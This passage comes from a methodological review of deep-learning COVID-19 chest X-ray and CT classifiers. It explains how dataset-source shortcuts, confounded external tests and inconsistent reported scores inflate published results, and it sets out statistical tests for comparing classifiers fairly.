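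Very high scores should raise suspicion. Harkness, Hall and Frangi (2022), in *The Pitfalls of Using Open Data to Develop Deep Learning Solutions*, note that results on open COVID-19 data surpassed pre-pandemic AI results for detecting pneumonia. Maguolo and Nanni cite an AUROC of 0.76 for separating pneumonia from healthy chests within ChestX-ray8. The many wrong labels in that dataset lower the score, but separating one kind of pneumonia from another should still be harder.

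### X-rays with the lungs hidden

Maguolo and Nanni measured how well a network could identify the collection an X-ray came from when most of the lungs were hidden. They used Cohen's collection, which then had 144 frontal X-rays, ChestX-ray8, the Kaggle set and CheXpert, a collection from Stanford Hospital. They shrank each image until its shorter side was 360 pixels and blacked out the central 300 by 300 pixels, which is about 69% of a square image. They then fine-tuned AlexNet, an early and fairly simple network, to identify the collection.

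The AUROC for distinguishing Cohen's images from those in ChestX-ray8, CheXpert and the Kaggle set was 0.93, 0.99 and 0.99, respectively. With smaller black squares, it ranged from 0.92 to 0.99, even when Maguolo and Nanni also evened out the contrast and trimmed the images to similar proportions. This network would have appeared to detect COVID-19 very well in a study that combined Cohen's COVID-19 images with controls from one of the other collections, although its input contained very little lung.

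The first confusion matrix gives a less impressive picture of the same network:

| Actual source | Called ChestX-ray8 | Called CheXpert | Called Kaggle | Called Cohen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray8 | 106,911 | 4,197 | 34 | 3,434 |
| CheXpert | 9 | 342 | 11 | 1 |
| Kaggle | 53 | 131 | 6,474 | 206 |
| Cohen | 33 | 13 | 10 | 88 |

AlexNet recognised only 88 of Cohen's 144 images, or 61%. The AUROC is still high because the network rarely attributed other images to Cohen's collection. It made this error on 3% of the ChestX-ray8 images, so a lower threshold could have caught more of Cohen's images with a moderate increase in false alarms.

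Most other metrics would be meaningless for this table. Maguolo and Nanni used 11-fold cross-validation on Cohen's collection, so each of its images appears once, but all 11 networks classified the same test images from the other three collections, so each of those appears 11 times. The printed counts give a precision of 88/3,729, or 2.4%, for Cohen's collection. Counting every image once raises it to about 21%. Accuracy is 93.3%, but labelling every image ChestX-ray8 would give 94.0%. On average, the repetition doesn't change the AUROC or the 61%, although the 61% depends on the decision rule.

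In a second experiment, Maguolo and Nanni trained AlexNet to separate Cohen's images from those in two of the control collections, then tested it on the third collection and held-out images from Cohen's. The AUROC fell to 0.68 when they left ChestX-ray8 out of training, 0.62 when they left out CheXpert, and 0.36 or 0.42 when they left out the Kaggle set, depending on how they had grouped Cohen's images. The lungs were still hidden, so these figures do not measure how well the network detects disease. A fair test would have given about 0.5, and values closer to 0.5 mean that the source of the images helped the network less.

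The AUROC of 0.36 means that the children's X-rays scored higher than Cohen's in 64% of pairs. Maguolo and Nanni attribute this to Cohen's images, which came from doctors all over the world, looking more like the two training control sets than the children's X-rays did. If the two classes in an external test come from different sources, the difference between sources can therefore make a classifier look much better or much worse than it is.

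### Running an external test

These problems suggest the following procedure:

1. Freeze the network, the preprocessing and the threshold before running the classifier on any external image.
2. Choose sites that supply both classes, preferably from the same months and the same machines.
3. Search for overlap with the training data. Public collections copy from one another, so compare the images themselves as well as file names and patient numbers.
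4. Within each site, check whether the image size, the view or the patient's age predicts the label.
5. Run the classifier once on each site.
6. For each site, report the number of patients in each class, the confusion matrix at the frozen threshold, and the AUROC with its confidence interval. Describe how ill the patients were.
7. If the results lead to changes in the classifier, test the new version at a site that played no part in them.

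A classifier can have a high AUROC on images pooled from several hospitals even if it cannot distinguish patients with COVID-19 from those without it at any one hospital. Suppose hospital A provides images of 90 patients with COVID-19 and 10 without, hospital B provides images of 10 with and 90 without, and the classifier scores every image from A at 0.9 and every image from B at 0.1. Its AUROC is 0.5 at each hospital, because patients with and without COVID-19 get the same score. On the pooled images its AUROC is 0.90, because most of the patients with COVID-19 come from A and most of those without it come from B.

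Averaging over sites hides less, but the average can still differ greatly from the results at individual sites. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven network designs on each of four large X-ray collections to detect general findings such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart. A ResNet-50 trained on ChestX-ray14, an expanded version of ChestX-ray8, had an AUROC of 0.91 on its own test images. Its AUROC was 0.88 on PadChest (from Spain), 0.66 on MIMIC-CXR (from Boston) and 0.54 on CheXpert. The average over these three collections is 0.69.

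Rafferty and Rajan also kept the thresholds fixed. When they moved a ResNet-50 from CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR, its sensitivity rose from 0.84 to 0.90, but its specificity fell from 0.79 to 0.32. A hospital that adopted this network without changes would get many false alarms. A new threshold would not have solved the problem, because the AUROC had fallen from 0.83 to 0.56.

### Six networks and three external datasets

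An experiment published in 2024 applied this kind of test to well-known COVID-19 classifiers. The researchers trained six networks on a public dataset with 184 COVID-19 X-rays from Cohen's collection and 5,000 controls from CheXpert, so the source gave away the label completely. Even the file size was a strong clue, since the control images measured at most 500 by 500 pixels and the COVID-19 images between 500 and 3,500 pixels. The researchers then tested the networks on three other datasets:

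- Set 1 has 152 newer COVID-19 images from Cohen's collection and 304 controls from a Brazilian hospital, so source and label coincide again. The researchers removed images they had already used but could not rule out all overlap.
- Set 2 has 1,752 COVID-19 images and 671 controls. Most come from hospitals around Valencia, but some of the COVID-19 images come from other countries.
- Set 3 has 426 COVID-19 images and 426 controls from one hospital in Granada, all from the same period and with the same view. It is the fairest of the three.

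The researchers also ran an occlusion test, in which they covered the lungs in the internal test images with a black box. As a control, they placed a box over a random part of each image instead. The table gives the AUROC in every test:

| Network | Internal | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 (Granada) | Random box | Lungs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkCovidNet | 1.000 | 0.553 | 0.552 | 0.510 | 0.999 | 0.842 |
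| ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.989 | 0.652 | 0.677 | 0.609 | 0.982 | 0.910 |
| DenseNet-121, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.946 | 0.718 | 0.569 | 0.571 | 0.917 | 0.877 |
| DenseNet-121, also pretrained on chest X-rays and private COVID-19 images | 0.881 | 0.782 | 0.825 | 0.772 | 0.864 | 0.614 |
| Four-layer network | 0.840 | 0.612 | 0.547 | 0.505 | 0.781 | 0.761 |
| DenseNet-121, also pretrained on chest X-rays | 0.629 | 0.672 | 0.764 | 0.743 | 0.597 | 0.453 |

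DarkCovidNet, whose original paper reported 98.1% accuracy, came first internally and fifth in Granada. With 426 images per class, random guessing gives an AUROC between about 0.46 and 0.54, so its AUROC of 0.510 in Granada is no evidence that it can detect COVID-19 there. The DenseNet in the last row came last internally but second in Granada, so a hospital that chose by internal score would have rejected it and picked DarkCovidNet, one of the worst networks on the Granada images.

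The ranking reversed because scores on the internal test depended mostly on recognising an image's source. DarkCovidNet could reach a perfect score that way, but the cues it used were missing or misleading in images from elsewhere. The last DenseNet was first trained to distinguish pneumonia from normal chests in ChestX-ray8, where both classes come from the same institution. Its features probably responded more to the lungs and less to image quality, which made it poor at recognising sources and better at finding disease. It may partly be detecting pneumonia in general, which would also classify many of the patients in Granada correctly.

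The occlusion results support this explanation. Covering the lungs reduced the AUROC of the last DenseNet to chance and that of the one with private COVID-19 images to 0.614. The other four networks kept an AUROC of at least 0.76 without the lungs, but none exceeded 0.61 in Granada. The score with the lungs covered matters more than the size of the drop. DarkCovidNet lost slightly more than the last DenseNet when the researchers covered the lungs instead of a random region, but it still separated the classes well.

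Maguolo and Nanni trained AlexNet on images with hidden lungs, which measures how much source information the dataset contains. This occlusion test covers the lungs only at test time, so it measures how much a trained classifier depends on what lies outside them. It needs no images from other hospitals, so any group can run it. But it misses shortcuts inside the lung area, such as contrast or sharpness, and the box may also cover a shortcut such as a text marker. The position and size of a box fitted to the lungs could also reveal the patient's build.

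The fourth network in the table had learned from more than 3,000 private COVID-19 images, so its good results are not due to general chest X-rays alone. Its AUROC in Granada was 0.637 before training on the confounded dataset and 0.772 afterwards. Even a badly confounded dataset can therefore improve a network that already has suitable features.

A drop in score can come from milder cases rather than from a shortcut. Maguolo and Nanni report that the group that collected the Granada images trained its own classifier on them, with an accuracy of 97% for severe cases, 88% for moderate ones and 66% for mild ones. It found no difference between infected people without symptoms and healthy people. An AUROC of 0.77 in Granada is therefore a better result than it seems, and any classifier will score lower at a hospital with many mild cases.

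### CT classifiers trained in several countries

Training on more sources is the obvious remedy. Nguyen, Kay and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Deep learning—based COVID-19 pneumonia classification using chest CT images*, using whole CT scans from a hospital in Dallas, six hospitals in China, a medical centre in Iran and municipal hospitals in Moscow. They trained the same network nine times on different combinations of these datasets, splitting the data by patient.

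Networks trained on a single dataset had AUROCs of 0.83 (Dallas), 0.99 (China) and 0.87 (Iran) on test patients from the same dataset. Adding Iranian scans to the training data raised the Dallas AUROC to 0.94, and adding Dallas scans raised the Iranian one to 0.93. These gains are uncertain. The Dallas test set had only 20 patients with COVID-19, so its AUROC of 0.83 has a margin of error of about 0.12. The control patients in the Iranian training, validation and test sets add up to 360, but the dataset has only 282, so some patients may have had scans in more than one set, which would make the Iranian scores less reliable.

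The networks did much worse on datasets they had not been trained on. Those trained on one dataset had AUROCs of 0.41 to 0.57 on the others, and those trained on two or three had 0.38 to 0.54, so even training on several sources did not help them classify scans from a new one. The network trained on Dallas and Iran classified 57% of the Chinese test scans correctly, while calling every scan negative would have been right for 63%.

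Differences in file formats may explain part of this failure. Some datasets stored the standard CT density units, while others stored relative brightness. Nguyen and colleagues rescaled every scan to run from 0 to 1, but the same tissue could still have a different brightness in each dataset. A hospital could correct this before using a classifier, so the networks may still have learned something about the disease despite these results.

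The Moscow dataset provided 856 COVID-19 scans and no usable controls. Adding it to the training data lowered the AUROC on the other three datasets, probably because the networks could learn that any scan from Moscow was positive. Nguyen and colleagues warn against taking positives from one source and negatives from another, and they expect classifiers to need fine-tuning at each hospital that uses them.

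### Papers that report good external scores

Some papers report much better results on outside data. Ullah, Usman and colleagues (2023), in *Densely attention mechanism based network for COVID-19 detection in chest X-rays*, trained a network called DAM-Net on four of the five collections in COVIDx and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this with three different test collections:

| Test collection | COVID-19 images | Other images | Accuracy |
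|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's collection | 187 | 73 | 93.07% |
| Actualmed | 58 | 127 | 94.59% |
| COVID-19 Chest X-ray Dataset Initiative | 55 | 0 | 90.90% |

The last accuracy is based on 50 correct answers out of 55. The test set has no negatives, so this accuracy is the same as the sensitivity, and a program that called every image positive would have scored 100%. The sensitivity estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 80% to 97%.

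The other two results deserve more weight because each collection supplied both classes. Giving every image the more common label would have achieved 72% accuracy on Cohen's collection and 69% on Actualmed, far below DAM-Net's accuracy. But accuracy alone doesn't show which errors the network made. If all ten errors on Actualmed were missed COVID-19 cases, the sensitivity would be 83%. If all 18 on Cohen's collection were false alarms, the specificity would be 75%. Ullah and colleagues do not mention checking for images that appear in more than one of the five collections, and other public collections are known to reuse Cohen's images. DAM-Net's results are the best evidence here that a COVID-19 X-ray classifier can work on a new source, but the evidence would be much stronger with a duplicate search and the full confusion matrices.

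Ullah and colleagues also present heat maps as evidence that DAM-Net uses the right parts of the image. A heat map shows which areas influenced the network's output, but not which features in those areas it used. Differences in contrast or sharpness also affect the lung area, so a network that relies on them as a shortcut can still produce a heat map that highlights the lungs.

In other papers, the abstract is more favourable than the results. In the abstract of *Comparative Evaluation of Deep Learning Models for Diagnosis of COVID-19*, Ferraz and Betini (2025) credit the Swin Transformer, a recent network design, with handling new datasets better. They trained it and two other networks on COVID-QU-Ex, a large public X-ray collection, and all three were close to perfect on that collection. On 513 X-rays of both classes from a single hospital in Curitiba, Brazil, the best AUROC was 0.5, no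 better than chance. A Swin Transformer trained on the Curitiba images themselves reached 0.94, so those images contain usable information, although some of it may be specific to that hospital rather than a sign of disease.

Their CT results were better. After training on slices from 104 patients in the HUST-19 collection, the three networks had AUROCs of about 0.75 to 0.78 on the São Paulo slices. This is a clear improvement on Silva and colleagues, who trained on COVID-CT and did no better than chance on the same slices. The difference may be because HUST-19 consists of hospital scans, while COVID-CT's images were copied from preprints. ResNet-50 had the highest AUROC, 0.78, ahead of the Swin Transformer. Its accuracy was only 62% on a nearly balanced set, but an AUROC of 0.78 would usually allow about 70% with a better threshold.

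Performance on new data also depends on how the network is trained. Rafferty and Rajan's ResNet-50, trained on ChestX-ray14, dropped to an AUROC of 0.54 on CheXpert. In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) trained and tested the smaller ResNet-18 on the same two datasets and got 0.85 after pretraining on ImageNet and 0.88 after pretraining on unlabelled chest X-rays. The two studies used different labels and training methods, so their results are not directly comparable, but a gap of 0.3 shows that performance does not have to collapse on new data. The small advantage of chest X-ray pretraining agrees with the Granada results, although Bouaziz and colleagues do not report how much their results vary between runs.

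### Whether large pretrained models still pick up the source

Many newer classifiers start from a model pretrained on hundreds of thousands of medical images. This model turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it, and a small classifier learns to predict the diagnosis from the embeddings. Pretraining on a much larger and more varied set of images might make the classifier less sensitive to where an image came from.

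The source of an image is still easy to detect. Rafferty and Rajan trained a network to tell their four collections apart, and it did so almost perfectly, even though they had used only one X-ray view.

To test whether a model's embeddings also contain information about an image's source, researchers use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the source from the embeddings. In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction*, Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026) freeze the model, take 7,000 images from each hospital dataset, train the probe on part of them and measure its accuracy on the rest. With two datasets, an accuracy of 50% would mean that the probe predicts the source no better than chance.

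Bouaziz and colleagues applied such probes to OpenI, a public X-ray collection, and could still recover the source from the embeddings. They had to infer the sources from how the dataset's files were organised, so these sources may not correspond to actual hospitals.

In *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) compared 18 public models by checking which ten X-rays each model ranked as most similar to a given one. On average, two models had fewer than one of the ten in common. Agreement depended more on the dataset the X-ray came from than on the findings in it, which suggests that the source still affects the embeddings.

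A successful probe shows that the embeddings contain information about the source, but a COVID-19 classifier built on them may not use it. If the classifier's training data contain both classes from every source, the source doesn't help predict the label, so the classifier is unlikely to rely on it. If the classes come from different sources, the classifier can learn to predict the label from the source, even when the embeddings come from a large pretrained model.

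Removing the source from the embeddings also makes the model less useful. Bouaziz and colleagues tried three methods of hiding the sources they had inferred, and the one that hid the source best reduced the model's usefulness the most. Some loss is to be expected, because features such as contrast carry information about both the scanner and the lungs.

An easier safeguard is to examine the dataset before training an image classifier. Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026), who work for the company Qanary, did this for public mammography datasets in *Label leakage through file headers*. They trained simple classifiers on information that should be unrelated to cancer and treated an AUROC above 0.60 as a reason to stop. In a local copy of one dataset, the width and height of the image files alone separated suspicious from normal mammograms with an AUROC of 1.00. In a public copy, the dimensions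 gave 0.98. Resizing all the images in that copy to 224 by 224 pixels removed this clue, but simple measures of sharpness and contrast still gave 0.85. The same check would have flagged the dataset of 184 COVID-19 images and 5,000 controls within minutes.

Passing the check does not prove that a dataset is clean. One part of another mammography dataset passed on both image size (0.50) and texture (0.58). Toufah and colleagues then tried the serial number in the patient identifier, which predicted cancer with an AUROC of 0.99.

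## Comparing published models

Papers that introduce a COVID-19 classifier often include a table of earlier classifiers and their scores, with the new one at the top. The earlier scores usually come straight from the original papers, so the table is a fair ranking only if six things match:

1. The classes are the same. If a paper prints its full three-class confusion matrix, a reader can merge two classes and recalculate the score.
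2. The test images are the same files. A shared dataset name is not enough. COVIDx has 13,975 images in the published COVID-Net paper, but 15,493 in the version listed by Panday, Kabir and Chowdhury (2021), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Techniques for Detecting and Diagnosing COVID-19*.
3. The unit is the same, whether slice, scan or patient.
4. The prevalence is the same, at least for accuracy, precision and F1.
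5. Both groups set the threshold by the same rule, such as 0.5 or the value that gives 90% sensitivity on validation patients.
6. The tuning histories are similar. The best of 15 versions on the test images has an advantage over a classifier that its developers tested once. So does a new network that its designers tuned for weeks, if they ran its rivals with default settings.

Readers can recalculate two classifiers' F1 scores at the same prevalence if both papers report sensitivity and specificity. Suppose classifier A has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 and an F1 of 0.95 on a balanced test set. Classifier B has a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.97 and an F1 of 0.83 on a set with 10% COVID-19 cases. A's reported F1 is much higher, but at 10% prevalence it would be 0.79, below B's. On a balanced set, B's F1 would be 0.93, slightly below A's.

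Differences in test images are harder to deal with, because the only reliable solution is to run both classifiers on the same images. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection* tested published X-ray classifiers this way, using independent data from several hospitals. The results contradicted many of the original papers, which had reported AUROCs above 0.90.

### An example with cross-validation

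Panday and colleagues' survey covers 98 papers. From ten of the X-ray studies, they conclude that 5-fold and 10-fold cross-validation "provide better results" than 4-fold. These are the ten:

| Folds | Classifier | Images | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | CoroNet | 1,300 | 89.60% accuracy |
| 5 | CovMUNET | 6,594 | 99.41% accuracy |
| 5 | ResNet | 2,186 | 98.00% accuracy |
| 5 | CovXNet | 6,161 | 97.40% accuracy |
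| 5 | DenseNet | 16,995 | 94.80% accuracy |
| 5 | VGG | 1,277 | 90.13% accuracy |
| 10 | MobileNet | 3,905 | 99.18% accuracy |
| 10 | DenseNet | 274 | 99.00% accuracy |
| 10 | COV-ELM | 9,521 | 95.00% F1 |
| 10 | ResNet-50, VGG16 and another network | 455 | 91.24% accuracy |

The conclusion is based on a single 4-fold study. The 5-fold results span more than nine points, and the lowest is only half a point above the 4-fold result. The studies also differ in their networks, images and metrics.

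The classes don't match either. CoroNet's developers report 89.6% accuracy on four classes: COVID-19, bacterial pneumonia, viral pneumonia and normal. CovXNet's developers report 97.4% for separating COVID-19 from normal chests and 90.2% on the same four classes as CoroNet. The survey mislabels CoroNet's 89.6% as a two-class result and CovXNet's 97.4% as a multi-class one. On four classes, CoroNet (4-fold cross-validation) and CovXNet (5-fold) differ by 0.6 percentage points.

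The number of folds should make little difference to accuracy. Moving from four folds to five raises the training share from 75% to 80% of the data. With the most favourable learning-curve exponent used earlier, that would remove about 2% of the errors, raising an accuracy of 89.6% to 89.8%. Ten folds would raise it to 90.2%.

In their survey, Panday and colleagues also list an accuracy of 97.37% for COVID-SDNet, the classifier built by the group that collected the Granada images. This appears to be its accuracy on severe cases only, which was far higher than on mild ones.

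### Checking whether the figures can all be true

Some errors are visible without the original data. The survey's highest accuracy for CT is 99.56%, but its table lists 42 test images for that study. With 42 images, one mistake gives an accuracy of 97.6% and no mistakes gives 100%, so a single test can't produce 99.56%. One mistake gives 99.56% only with about 227 test images. Either the accuracy or the size of the test set is wrong, or the accuracy is an average over several tests.

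Accuracy must also lie between sensitivity (recall) and specificity, which is quick to check. In Parsarad and colleagues' table of slice-wise and subject-wise results, ResNet50V2 has a slice-wise accuracy of 0.84, but with its recall of 0.46 and specificity of 0.76, the accuracy can't exceed 0.76. The subject-wise row for M1-COVID is also impossible, because its accuracy of 0.58 exceeds both its recall of 0.40 and its specificity of 0.56.

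Precision can help to locate the error, because together with recall and specificity it determines the prevalence:

prevalence/(1 − prevalence) = precision × (1 − specificity)/((1 − precision) × recall)

For ResNet50V2, precision is 0.64, so the ratio of positive to negative cases is 0.64 × 0.24/(0.36 × 0.46) = 0.93 and the prevalence is 48%. This gives a negative predictive value of 0.60, which matches the table. Four of the five figures are therefore consistent, and they imply an accuracy of 0.62 instead of the reported 0.84.

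VGG16's slice-wise accuracy of 0.84 passes the simple check because it lies between the recall of 0.38 and the specificity of 0.87. But the precision of 0.73 again implies a prevalence of 48%, which would make the accuracy 0.63. The same calculation gives subject-wise accuracies of roughly 0.52 for ResNet50V2 and 0.56 for VGG16. The subject-wise split probably lowered accuracy by about 10 points for ResNet50V2 and 8 for VGG16, not the 25 and 22 in the table. The other four networks with large drops have plausible slice-wise figures, so the main finding still holds.

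*Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2023) turns such checks into a general method. If the numbers of positive and negative cases are known, the numbers of true positives and true negatives determine the whole confusion matrix. A program can try every possible pair of these two numbers and check whether any pair reproduces all the reported scores after rounding. If none does, either a score or the description of the experiment is wrong. The method involves no probability, so it can't raise a false alarm by chance.

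The 2023 paper on the *mlscorecheck* software has an example with 100 positives and 1,000 negatives, where the reported sensitivity is 0.81, the accuracy is 0.8464 and the F1 is 0.4894. The sensitivity gives 81 true positives and 19 false negatives. The accuracy gives 931 correct classifications out of 1,100, so there are 850 true negatives and 150 false positives. F1 must then be 162/(162 + 150 + 19), or 0.4894, so the three scores are consistent. If the reported F1 had been 0.59, no confusion matrix would have matched all three scores.

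Even papers in this field can contain typing errors. An example in Fazekas and Kovács' paper has 1,000 positives, 6,000 negatives and a stated accuracy of 0.6801. They list two pairs of counts as fitting, 743 true positives with either 4,031 or 4,032 true negatives, but both pairs give an accuracy of 0.682, probably because of a typing error in the stated figure.

How to check cross-validated scores depends on how the researchers combined the results from the folds. If they added up the counts over all folds, the same test applies. If they averaged the fold scores, the program has to find counts for every fold that produce the reported averages. Fazekas and Kovács can do this for accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and balanced accuracy. When the make-up of the folds is unknown, the program tries every possibility.

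Checking whether reported scores are mathematically consistent revealed leakage in a study that predicted premature birth from electrical signals of the womb. The dataset had 38 positive and 262 negative recordings, and the study reported an accuracy of 94.47%, a sensitivity of 91.39% and a specificity of 97.33% from 5-fold cross-validation. With those counts, the reported sensitivity and specificity would give an accuracy of about 96.6%, and none of the 918 possible ways to fill the folds reproduced all three scores. But the study's researchers had also generated artificial positives, bringing the total to 244. With 244 positives among 506 recordings, the expected accuracy is 94.47%, which matches the reported figure. The artificial positives had probably been in the test folds, where they closely resembled recordings in the training folds. Another group had already reached the same conclusion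 by reimplementing the methods of 11 papers.

In 100 papers about finding blood vessels in photographs of the retina, some researchers counted every pixel of the image, and others counted only those inside the circular area that shows the eye. Similar checks showed that about 30% of the scores fitted neither method. The pixels outside the circle make up about 30% of the image, contain no vessels and are easy to classify, so counting them raises accuracy and specificity. The papers ranked both kinds of score together, but the two kinds weren't comparable, even though everyone had used the same test images.

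Fazekas and Kovács also looked at ten highly cited papers on skin lesions, seven of which gave enough detail to test. Two had no inconsistencies, three had a few that could be typing errors, and two had more serious problems. In one of those last two, the researchers averaged sensitivity over both classes, weighted by class size, which makes it equal to accuracy. A COVID-19 paper that reports identical sensitivity and accuracy may have done the same. If so, readers can't use its sensitivity to work out how many cases the classifier missed.

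Passing these checks proves little. A slice-wise split or a shortcut can produce figures that agree perfectly with one another.

### Testing two classifiers on the same images

Even on the same images, two accuracies alone can't show whether a small difference is due to chance. It also matters which patients each classifier got wrong. Suppose classifiers A and B diagnose the same 400 patients, and A is right about 368 (92%) and B about 356 (89%). Their mistakes could overlap in different ways:

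| | Less overlap | More overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 344 | 354 |
| Only A right | 24 | 14 |
| Only B right | 12 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 30 |

McNemar's test uses only the patients whom exactly one classifier got right. If A and B were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the correct one for any of these patients. With less overlap, A is correct for 24 of 36, and equally good classifiers would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, 6.5% of the time. With more overlap, A is correct for 14 of 16, and the corresponding figure is 0.4%. The accuracies are the same in both columns, but only the second column is good evidence that A is better.

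The evidence for a given lead is strongest when B is never right where A is wrong. The two-sided p-value is then 2 × 0.5^d for a lead of d test cases, which is 6.3% for five cases and 3.1% for six. A lead of fewer than six cases therefore cannot be significant at the usual 5% level. Readers can calculate the lead from the two accuracies and the size of the test set. Silva and colleagues' lead of three or four images on COVID-CT is too small to be significant, even before allowing for the 15 versions they tried.

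DeLong's test is the usual choice for AUROC. It assigns each COVID-19 patient the share of patients without COVID-19 who score lower, and each patient without COVID-19 the share of COVID-19 patients who score higher. The average in either group is the AUROC. For the eight images used earlier, the values are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5 for COVID-19 and 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1 for the others, so both averages are 0.8125. The test estimates the variance of the AUROC by dividing the variance of each group's values by the group's size and adding the two results. Here the standard error is 0.17, so the AUROC estimate from eight images is very imprecise. To compare two classifiers, a researcher subtracts one classifier's values from the other's for each patient, then uses these differences to calculate the standard error of the difference in AUROC in the same way.

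F1 has no equally simple formula, but a paired bootstrap works for it and for most other metrics:

1. Draw as many patients as the test set contains, at random and with replacement.
2. Calculate both classifiers' F1 on this same sample and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat several thousand times.
4. Take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. If it excludes zero, chance is an unlikely explanation.

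McNemar's test, DeLong's test and the bootstrap all treat cases as independent. CT slices from the same patient are not independent, so a researcher should combine them into one decision per patient before using either test, or resample whole patients in the bootstrap.

Researchers often compare two methods by using a t-test on their score differences over many random splits. The test makes differences look too certain because it treats the splits as independent experiments, although they reuse the same patients. *Inference for the Generalization Error* (Nadeau and Bengio, 2003) proposes a correction that replaces the factor 1/J in the variance of the average difference with 1/J + (test cases/training cases), where J is the number of splits.

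Suppose model A beats model B by an average of 1.5 points over ten 80:20 splits, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The ordinary standard error is 1.5 × √0.1, or 0.47 points, which makes the lead look clearly significant. The corrected standard error is 1.5 × √(0.1 + 0.25), or 0.89 points, so the lead is no longer significant. With 100 splits, the ordinary standard error would shrink to 0.15 points, but the corrected one only to 0.76, because more splits do not add patients. The correction is an approximation, since the true correlation between splits is unknown.

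### How often claimed gains could be chance

Few medical imaging papers test their comparisons for statistical significance. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 126 papers on classification and 221 on segmentation (outlining structures in an image) from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference in the field. More than 80% of the 347 papers claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested for significance. An earlier paper from the same group, *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024), found that only one of the 221 segmentation papers gave confidence intervals.

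In the classification papers, the typical lead in accuracy was one percentage point, and the typical test set had 500 images. Such a lead amounts to five images, one fewer than the minimum needed for a statistically significant result (p < 0.05) in McNemar's test.

Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the probability that each paper's best method was no better than the runner-up. They did not have the predictions for individual images, so they used other datasets to estimate how often two methods are right on the same images. The probability exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. It exceeded 30% in 58% and 25%, respectively. Assuming higher or lower overlap between the methods did not change the overall findings. A test set would need at least 4,000 images to support a one-point gain in accuracy.

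A method with a 10% probability of being no better is still probably better, so this result does not mean that 86% of the claims are false. But the calculation covers only chance in the selection of test images, not leakage or picking the best of many versions, both of which would make the claims less reliable. The papers cover many diseases, but COVID-19 studies with a few dozen positive test cases are unlikely to do better.

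### Why systematic reviews disagree

Three systematic reviews of the early COVID-19 literature were highly critical:

- Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, covered 66 models from 51 studies up to 7 April 2020. Of these, 34 were diagnostic models based on medical images. They rated every model at high or unclear risk of bias, mainly because of unrepresentative control patients, overfitting and vague reporting.
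- Montazeri, ZahediNasab and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning Models for Image-Based Diagnosis and Prognosis of COVID-19*, reviewed 44 studies up to 24 May 2020. Their abstract puts all of them at high risk of bias, although their table rates 41 as high and three as unclear.
- Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, searched for papers from 1 January to 3 October 2020. They found 2,212, kept 415 after a first screening and 62 after a check of quality, and judged none of the models to be of potential clinical use.

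The searches overlap, so these are not three independent samples. They also end in 2020 and say little about later classifiers.

Tzeng, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Chest X-ray for the Diagnosis of COVID-19*. They combined nine X-ray studies published up to May 2022 and found a sensitivity of 94.7%, a specificity of 96.1% and an AUROC of 0.98. They rated about 90% of the studies at low risk of bias.

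Part of the disagreement comes from the rating tools. Wynants et al. and Montazeri et al. used PROBAST, a tool for prediction models. It has four domains: participants, predictors (here the images), outcome and analysis. A study at high risk of bias in any one domain is rated high risk overall. Most studies fail in the analysis domain, which includes questions about sample size and overfitting. Tzeng et al. used QUADAS-2, a tool for studies of diagnostic tests. Its domains are patient selection, the test being studied, the reference standard, and the flow and timing of patients through the study. None of them covers how researchers fitted or tuned a model, so a study with severe overfitting could still get a good rating.

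High-risk PROBAST ratings are also common for other kinds of model. Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models*, applied PROBAST to 152 machine-learning studies from 2018 and 2019, excluding those that used machine learning to read images. They rated 148 of 171 analyses (87%) at high risk of bias. A high-risk rating does not by itself show how inflated a score is.

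However, the choice of tool doesn't fully explain the low-risk ratings. Seven of the nine studies in the meta-analysis had a case-control design, in which researchers collect known cases and known controls separately instead of testing everyone with suspected COVID-19. QUADAS-2 includes a question about whether a study avoided this design, because it tends to exaggerate a test's accuracy. Consistent with this, the seven case-control studies had sensitivities of 95% to 100%, while the other two had 79% and 87%.

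Comparisons also depend on which studies are included. Tzeng and colleagues included only studies that reported measures such as sensitivity, specificity and AUROC, which narrowed a very large literature to nine studies. One study supplied almost half of the 39,603 participants, and only two tested on external data. Average sensitivity was higher in those two than in the other seven, which Tzeng and colleagues take as support for using the classifiers in practice. But two studies are too few to support that conclusion, and researchers may be less likely to publish an external test that went badly.

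One of the nine studies also appears under the wrong name. The table credits it to a South Korean group whose cited paper is about CT, but the network, the 125 COVID-19 images and the 1,000 controls match DarkCovidNet. The row gives a sensitivity of 95.13% and a specificity of 95.3%. Accuracy on the same images must lie between those two values, but DarkCovidNet's two-class accuracy is 98.1%, so at least one of the three figures is wrong or measures something else. The meta-analysis included this row in its combined result.

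The critical reviews are the better guide to how much to trust a typical early paper, because they included far more studies and examined their analyses. They can't show how well a particular classifier would work, because that requires testing it on new patients.

### Shared challenges

A challenge with a hidden test set solves several of these problems. The organisers publish training images, withhold the test labels and score every team's predictions in the same way. All teams then have the same classes, test images, unit, prevalence and metric, and none can train on the test labels.

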